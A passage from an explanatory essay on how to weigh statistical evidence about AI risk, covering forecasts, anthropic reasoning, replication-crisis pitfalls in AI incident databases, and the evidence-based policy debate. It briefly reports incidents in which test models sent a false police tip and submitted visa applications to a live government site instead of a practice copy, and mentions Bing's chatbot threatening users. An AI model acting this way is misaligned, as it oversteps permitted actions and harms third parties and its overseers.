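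The forecasts assume that the tail keeps its shape and that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. The experiment tested the first assumption over three orders of magnitude. It could not test the second, because the queries that stood in for real use came from the same source as the test set. Real users include people who deliberately search for a query that works and then share it. The method also predicts only behaviours that someone thought to measure, and several more steps would have to follow a harmful reply before a catastrophe occurred.

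### Asking experts

When neither near misses nor tests are available, analysts can ask people who know the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term predictions) spent months debating the risks to humanity. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

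Using either figure means assuming that skill or knowledge shown on other questions carries over to this one. Feedback can't test that assumption in time to be useful. If the world reaches 2100 safely, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate over the specialists' by a factor of $0.9962/0.97$, or 1.03. Questions that resolve sooner offer a partial check, and on some of them both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Expert estimates are still better than treating the risk as zero without saying so, provided decision-makers see the whole range rather than a single median.

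### Yesterday's system and tomorrow's

Even a long record covers only the systems and uses that produced it. A chatbot that could not write a working cyberattack would never have carried one out, however badly it was designed. We can learn almost nothing from its clean record about a later model that can write one.

Rapid growth in AI use makes the absence of a catastrophe even less reassuring. In the usage index of Trout and colleagues, use of AI rose 19-fold in two years. At that pace, cumulative use doubles in less than six months. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other evidence should therefore infer from a history without a catastrophe an even chance of avoiding one over the next six months, assuming the systems stay the same.

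Self-driving cars change too. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this problem by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to show human-level safety with 95% confidence. The new version then needs:

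| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor could discard the old record and start again with 69 million only if they had a fresh 90% belief that the new version meets the engineering goal, and they have only said that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. The same calculation applies to a move to a new city. A very long clean record for the old version can even raise the distance required of the new one, because in the worst case the record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

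### Observers exist only where nobody went extinct

A record of human history has a peculiar gap. Nobody can look back on an event that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people will therefore underestimate the rate of disasters that usually end in extinction. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

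$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, only 9% of surviving civilisations would find a catastrophe in their past. Someone who used that share as an estimate of $P$ would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that this is a bias in how we should reason from the historical record. A central question is whether our own survival counts as evidence. A high risk makes survival less likely, so someone who counts survival as evidence should lower their estimate of the risk. Suppose $P$ is either 50% or 1%, each equally probable at first, $Q$ is 10%, and the record shows no catastrophe. Someone who counts survival as evidence raises the probability of the safer value to 66%, while someone who takes survival for granted raises it only to 52%. On the second view, a clean record is very weak evidence of safety, though still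 not evidence of danger.

The dispute matters little for disasters that leave most people alive, because the two answers converge as $Q$ approaches 1. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would leave plenty of witnesses, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence, with the same limits as any other evidence from a small exposure.

*An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to estimate an upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. It concludes that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, since a higher rate would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. The paper also considers observer selection and judges it unlikely to overturn this result. But the limit covers only hazards that were present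 throughout those 200,000 years, such as asteroids and volcanoes, so it does not apply to AI.

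## Lessons from the replication crisis for evidence used in AI policy

Psychologists learned in the 2010s that published results can be unreliable even when the formulas behind them are correct. When other teams repeated experiments that had used standard tests and passed peer review, many of the effects shrank or disappeared. Three causes of this replication crisis are just as common in work on AI incidents: analysts make choices after seeing the data, samples are small, and striking results are more likely to reach the public.

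The best-known evidence came in 2015 from a team led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, which had repeated 100 psychology studies. According to The New York Times (2026), the team matched the original results 39% of the time. Almost all the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did.

A much larger project, SCORE, has since tested papers from across the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. The samples were large enough to give a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size. The new tests found a significant result that fitted the original claim for 49% of the papers, and one that contradicted it for about 10%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the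 original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

The replication rate itself ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of thirteen definitions of a successful replication was used. These rates are for social science papers from 2009 to 2018, so we can't use them to estimate what share of claims about AI incidents is wrong.

### Forking paths

In 2011 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed how easily the ordinary choices researchers make can produce false results. They simulated experiments with no real effect, in which the researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, adjust for gender and drop one of the conditions. This researcher found a significant result 61% of the time instead of 5%. In a real experiment, they used the same freedom to reach the false conclusion that listening to a Beatles song made students about a year and a half younger.

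Nobody has to try dozens of analyses for this to happen. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four procedures, where $y$ is the data, $T$ is the test and $\phi$ stands for all the choices about how to analyse the data:

1. $T(y)$: only one test is possible.
2. $T(y;\phi)$: the researcher fixes the choices in advance.
3. $T(y;\phi(y))$: the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
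4. $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

A p-value is valid if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data showed. Gelman and Loken argue that many honest researchers let the data influence their choice of test while believing they chose it in advance. Suppose an analyst sees that total incidents have hardly changed but serious ones have risen, and reasonably decides that serious incidents matter most. If the total had risen and serious incidents had not, the same analyst might have decided, just as reasonably, that severity labels are too unreliable to use. The analyst runs only one test in either case, but has two chances of finding an increase.

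Someone studying a single incident trend has at least five such choices:

- the database: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor or the AIAAIC Repository
- the date: when the harm happened, when someone detected it or when the database listed it
- the severity cut-off: all incidents, those with realised harm or only those with serious harm
- the window: calendar years, the last 12 months against the previous 12, or the latest quarter against the same quarter a year earlier
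- the denominator: none, the number of users or the volume of news about AI

Five choices with three options each give $3^5=243$ possible analyses. If nothing had changed, about 12 of them would be significant at the 5% level on average. The analyses overlap heavily, but even if they amounted to only ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%.

The choice of date can move an incident by months. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. A quarterly chart would put the episode in the third quarter if it used the date of the tip or of its detection, and in the fourth if it used the date the police heard about it.

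Forking paths begin before any statistical test, as the title of the blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) indicates. For incident data, processing includes merging duplicates and assigning labels. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

### Preregistration and held-out periods

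Preregistration turns the third procedure into the second. Before seeing the data, the analyst publishes a dated plan that fixes the choices, and then reports any departure from it. This is harder for incident records than for a laboratory experiment, because the data are already public and the analyst has probably read the headlines. A plan written in December 2026 therefore adds little credibility to an analysis of a trend in 2026, but much more to an analysis of incidents in 2027.

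The plan should also specify how to treat late reports, for instance by counting only incidents listed within 120 days of the harm in both periods. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes another method, which uses the usual pattern of delays to estimate how many reports have yet to arrive. Both methods assume that reporting speed has not changed.

If waiting for new incidents would take too long, an analyst can hold out part of the existing record. They might explore the data up to 2024, choose one definition and one test, and then apply them once to the 2025 data. The held-out data have to stay out of every earlier step. In the MIT pilot, by contrast, the team tuned its labelling instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them. When events are rare, holding out data leaves few incidents for the test, and testing on half of them makes the standard error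 about 41% larger than testing on all of them.

### Running every reasonable analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every defensible combination of choices and publishes all the results. The analyst may still prefer some choices, but readers can see how much those preferences affect the results. In this invented example, the analyst asks whether AI agents leaked data more often in 2025 than in 2024, and can choose between two databases, two severity cut-offs and two kinds of date. The last column assumes that use of agents grew by a factor of 1.5.

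| Database | Severity | Date | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio | p-value | Ratio after allowing for use |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | All | Harm | 14 | 22 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| A | All | Listing | 11 | 27 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| A | Serious | Harm | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| A | Serious | Listing | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| B | All | Harm | 31 | 40 | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| B | All | Listing | 24 | 49 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 1.4 |
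| B | Serious | Harm | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | Serious | Listing | 6 | 11 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 1.2 |

An advocate could publish the sixth row, which shows a doubling (p = 0.005), and a company could publish the seventh, which shows a fall of a third per unit of use. Both calculations are correct. Only two of the 16 ratios differ significantly from 1, and both are based on listing dates without adjusting for use.

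Counting the significant results in the table is misleading, though, because the rows reuse the same incidents and so aren't separate pieces of evidence. The four rows for serious incidents also contain too few events to detect anything short of a very large change. Switching from harm dates to listing dates raises the ratio every time, which is more useful because the analyst now knows to investigate reporting delays first. A multiverse analysis can also mislead if someone adds poor analyses to hide a real effect, so each option needs a justification.

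Independent analysts often analyse the same data differently, even when they are answering the same question. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's many-analysts study, in which at least five people reanalysed the original data for one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original to within 0.05 standard deviations, and 57% did to within 0.2. The conclusions agreed more often. Reanalysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of cases, found no effect or an inconclusive one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

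People who study AI incidents would probably disagree more than Aczel's reanalysts did. The reanalysts all received the same dataset, while people who study incidents also have to choose a database and decide what counts as one event. A funder could measure the disagreement cheaply by giving three teams the same question and publishing all three answers.

### Why small samples exaggerate

Low power is usually described as a risk of missing real changes. It also distorts the changes that analysts do find. Suppose the true rate of some incident rises by 20%, so that the expected counts are 20 in the first year and 24 in the second. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of

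$$\sqrt{\frac1{20}+\frac1{24}}=0.303,$$

and the true change on that scale is $\ln1.2=0.182$, or only 0.60 standard errors. A two-sided 5% test needs an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The chance of getting one is

$$P(Z>1.96-0.60)+P(Z<-1.96-0.60)=0.087+0.005=0.092,$$

where $Z$ follows the standard bell curve. The power is therefore about 9%.

An increase is significant only if the observed ratio exceeds $e^{1.96\times0.303}$, or about 1.8, so an estimate equal to the true ratio of 1.2 can never be significant in a study of this size. The exact test is a little stricter and requires the 44 incidents to split at least as unevenly as 15 and 29. The significant increases have a typical ratio of about 2.1, so the press would report a real rise of 20% as a doubling.

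Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named two errors of this kind in 2014. The exaggeration error is the factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect on average, here about 4 on the log scale. The sign error is the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, here $0.005/0.092$, or about 6%. Both get worse when incidents cluster. If the variance is five times the mean, the power falls to 6%, the ratio has to exceed 3.8 to be significant, and 22% of significant results have the wrong sign.

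The calculation needs a plausible size for the true change, which should come from outside the data. Using the observed ratio would be circular, because the calculation is meant to check that ratio. An analyst who sees a doubling in a category with about 40 incidents can check whether other evidence, such as usage figures or company logs, makes a doubling believable. If not, it is more honest to lead with a range that includes small changes than with the estimate.

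The real solution to small samples is more data. Tyner and colleagues used large samples and found that effects tend to shrink when studies are big enough to measure them. Where there are too few incidents for that, analysts can cover a longer period, pool similar categories or accept that they can't answer the question from the records yet.

### Striking counts and clean records

Selective publication makes this exaggeration look like a consensus. In an invented example, 40 organisations each track a different harm, and the expected count for every harm has risen by 20%, from 20 incidents to 24. On average, three or four will find a significant increase. If only those organisations issue press releases, readers will see several independent reports of incidents doubling, which appear to confirm one another.

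Academic journals have had a problem with selective publication for decades. Tyner and colleagues looked at every outcome in a sample of 200 papers and estimated that 90% of the 3,066 results were statistically significant. Studies with 50% power would produce significant results only half the time even if every hypothesis were true, so many nonsignificant results probably went unpublished.

Companies have the opposite incentive, which is to publicize clean records. At the human crash rate, a fleet would have a 21% chance of driving Tesla's 380,000 miles without a police-reportable crash. If ten companies no safer than human drivers each drove that far, there would be a 91% chance that at least one could announce a perfect record. Those whose fleets had crashed would have no reason to publicize their results. A record can also look clean because nobody looked hard enough for incidents. Sidhu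 and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

Selection also affects which harms reach a database. In addition to the filters described earlier, governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Trout and colleagues also warn that OpenAI and Anthropic may change what they detect and disclose from one period to the next.

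A company that discloses incidents can look worse than competitors that don't. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website instead of a practice copy. Hoefer observes that the details in such a report that help prevent the next incident would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In the same month, US agencies published voluntary practices that include channels for reporting control incidents and near misses. These channels should produce more reports to learn from, but the number of reports will still depend on who chooses to submit them.

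The best remedy for selective publication is to commit to publishing before the result is known. Some journals accept a study based on its plan and publish it whatever the result. An incident tracker can do much the same by issuing figures on fixed dates, in the same table and with the same prominence whether they rise or fall. A company can announce at the start of a trial when it will report and what it will count.

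Publishing the data also helps others reproduce the results. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE could obtain data for only 24% of 600 papers. The team could at least approximately reproduce 91% of results when researchers had shared both data and code, compared with 38% when it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Incident databases change every week, so readers will have to rebuild the dataset if the analyst doesn't save and publish a copy.

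### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Standards like these take time to meet. A category with 44 incidents every two years would take about 43 years to accumulate the roughly 950 needed to confirm a 20% rise. If a government waited for statistically significant results, people could be exposed to a growing harm in the meantime, and an industry opposed to regulation could keep asking for more studies.

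This argument became prominent after a fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should rest on a high standard of evidence, because laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. It called for research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. It also proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses to conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, so that people who disagree about the future could agree in advance on what to do if one of those conditions is met.

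Marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it, is a useful idea for anyone who works with incidents. A thousand recorded scams that used cloned voices do not show that AI caused a thousand extra scams, since some of the criminals would have phoned their victims anyway. To estimate how many scams AI added, an analyst needs fraud figures that include scams without AI.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies disclose selectively; Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and unprecedented harms have no record at all. They note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions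 before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in nine attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 28%.

They also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for delay, and point out that five of the 2024 essay's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not list. Those ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

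The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

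Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the burden of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible next to the societal risks of AI. The burden should be compared with how much the paperwork would reduce those risks, which nobody has measured. A badly designed reporting rule could even reduce the evidence. They themselves quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, and a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully, unless the rule also requires it to look.

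The two sides have since moved closer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, prediction and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harms. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, which presents a 2025 *Science* article by Bommasani and 19 co-authors, urges policymakers to help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Both sides now want governments to produce evidence as well as use it. They still disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a costly restriction against a harm that has never happened.

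*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose writing group included both Bommasani and Casper, calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how governments should resolve the dilemma.

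### Believing a claim and acting on it

Separating the standard for believing a claim from the threshold for acting on it resolves some of the dispute. People buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, it pays for itself on average when the probability of the loss is above 1%. The precaution can therefore be worthwhile even when the loss is unlikely and no significance test could establish that it will happen.

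Real precautions often fail and sometimes do harm. If a precaution costs $C$, causes additional harm $H$ and prevents a share $e$ of an expected loss $L$, it is worth taking when the probability $p$ of the loss satisfies

$$p>\frac{C+H}{eL}.$$

With $C=1$, $L=100$, a harm of 1 and a precaution that works half the time, the threshold rises from 1% to 4%.

The same evidence can therefore justify one response and not another. In the earlier example of a classifier that searched for harmful conversations, only 12% of the flags were correct. If the flags concerned suicide, 12% would be enough reason to show the user a helpline number, since doing so by mistake would do almost no harm. It would be a poor reason to send the police, because 88% of the visits would go to people who were not in danger, and some of those visits would end badly. People can't usefully debate whether the classifier is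 reliable enough until they know what a flag will lead to.

The argument is weakest when the probability is a guess. The forecasters described in the previous section gave median probabilities of 3% and 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI, one above and one below a 1% threshold. Averaging the guesses doesn't help much, because the highest one dominates. If one adviser says 0.1% and another 10%, the average is about 5%, so whoever is most willing to name a large number has the most influence on the policy. Guesses about the size of the loss have the same effect. Someone who puts the loss at a million can justify the precaution with a probability of one in a million, which nobody can check.

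Accepting every such guess would be expensive. Suppose a government takes 200 precautions, each costing 1, because someone has estimated that each prevents a 1% chance of losing 100. If the true probabilities average 0.1%, the government spends 200 to prevent expected losses of 20. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. Delaying an AI system that finds cancers might carry a small chance of a great loss, and a calculation that includes only the dangers of releasing the system will always favor delay.

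In 1976 the US government had to decide how to respond to a new swine flu that had killed one soldier at an army base, when experts could only guess at the chance of a pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Preparing for a pandemic may still have been right on the evidence available. But Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have stockpiled the doses and waited for signs that the virus was spreading.

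Splitting a decision in this way can ease the evidence dilemma. In an invented example, the probability of a loss of 100 over the next four years is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. A precaution that removes the risk costs 0.25 a year. A one-year study of negligible cost would reveal which probability is correct.

| Policy | Expected cost, including losses |
|---|---:|
| Never act | 2.55 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 1.05 |
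| Act for all four years | 1.00 |
| Act during the study, then decide | 0.66 |

Waiting is slightly worse than acting permanently, because the year of exposure offsets most of the study's benefit. Acting temporarily while the study is under way is much better than either. This works only if the precaution is reversible, the study is carried out, and officials are willing to end the measure if the risk proves small. Governments are often bad at ending measures, which is the entrenchment that Bengio and colleagues warn about. An expiry date in the original decision would help.

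Incident records fit into the first stage. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats media reports as an early-warning signal and an incomplete measure of harm. A cluster of three incidents can justify preserving logs, questioning a company or adding a temporary safeguard. A permanent ban would need better evidence about how often such incidents occur and why, unless the possible harm is very large and the ban has only minor downsides.

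### A checklist for reporting an incident analysis

1. State the question, the case definition and the unit of count, and say whether you fixed them before or after seeing the data.
2. Name the database, the date you copied it and the date field you used. Publish the incident IDs, the rule for merging duplicates and any code or labelling instructions.
3. Give the raw counts next to every rate or percentage, and say where the exposure figure came from. If there isn't one, describe the result as a change in recorded incidents.
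4. Give an interval, and explain how it allows for clustered incidents.
5. Say how large a change the data could have detected. Don't present "no significant increase" as evidence of stability if only a tripling would have been significant.
6. Show the results of the other reasonable choices of database, date, severity, window and denominator, including those that weaken the finding.
7. Work out how much reporting would have to have changed to explain the result.
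8. Disclose who paid for the work, and whether you would have published the opposite result.
9. Keep any recommendation separate from the finding. State what the action would cost, what harm it might do, how probable the danger has to be to justify it, and what evidence would lead you to withdraw it.
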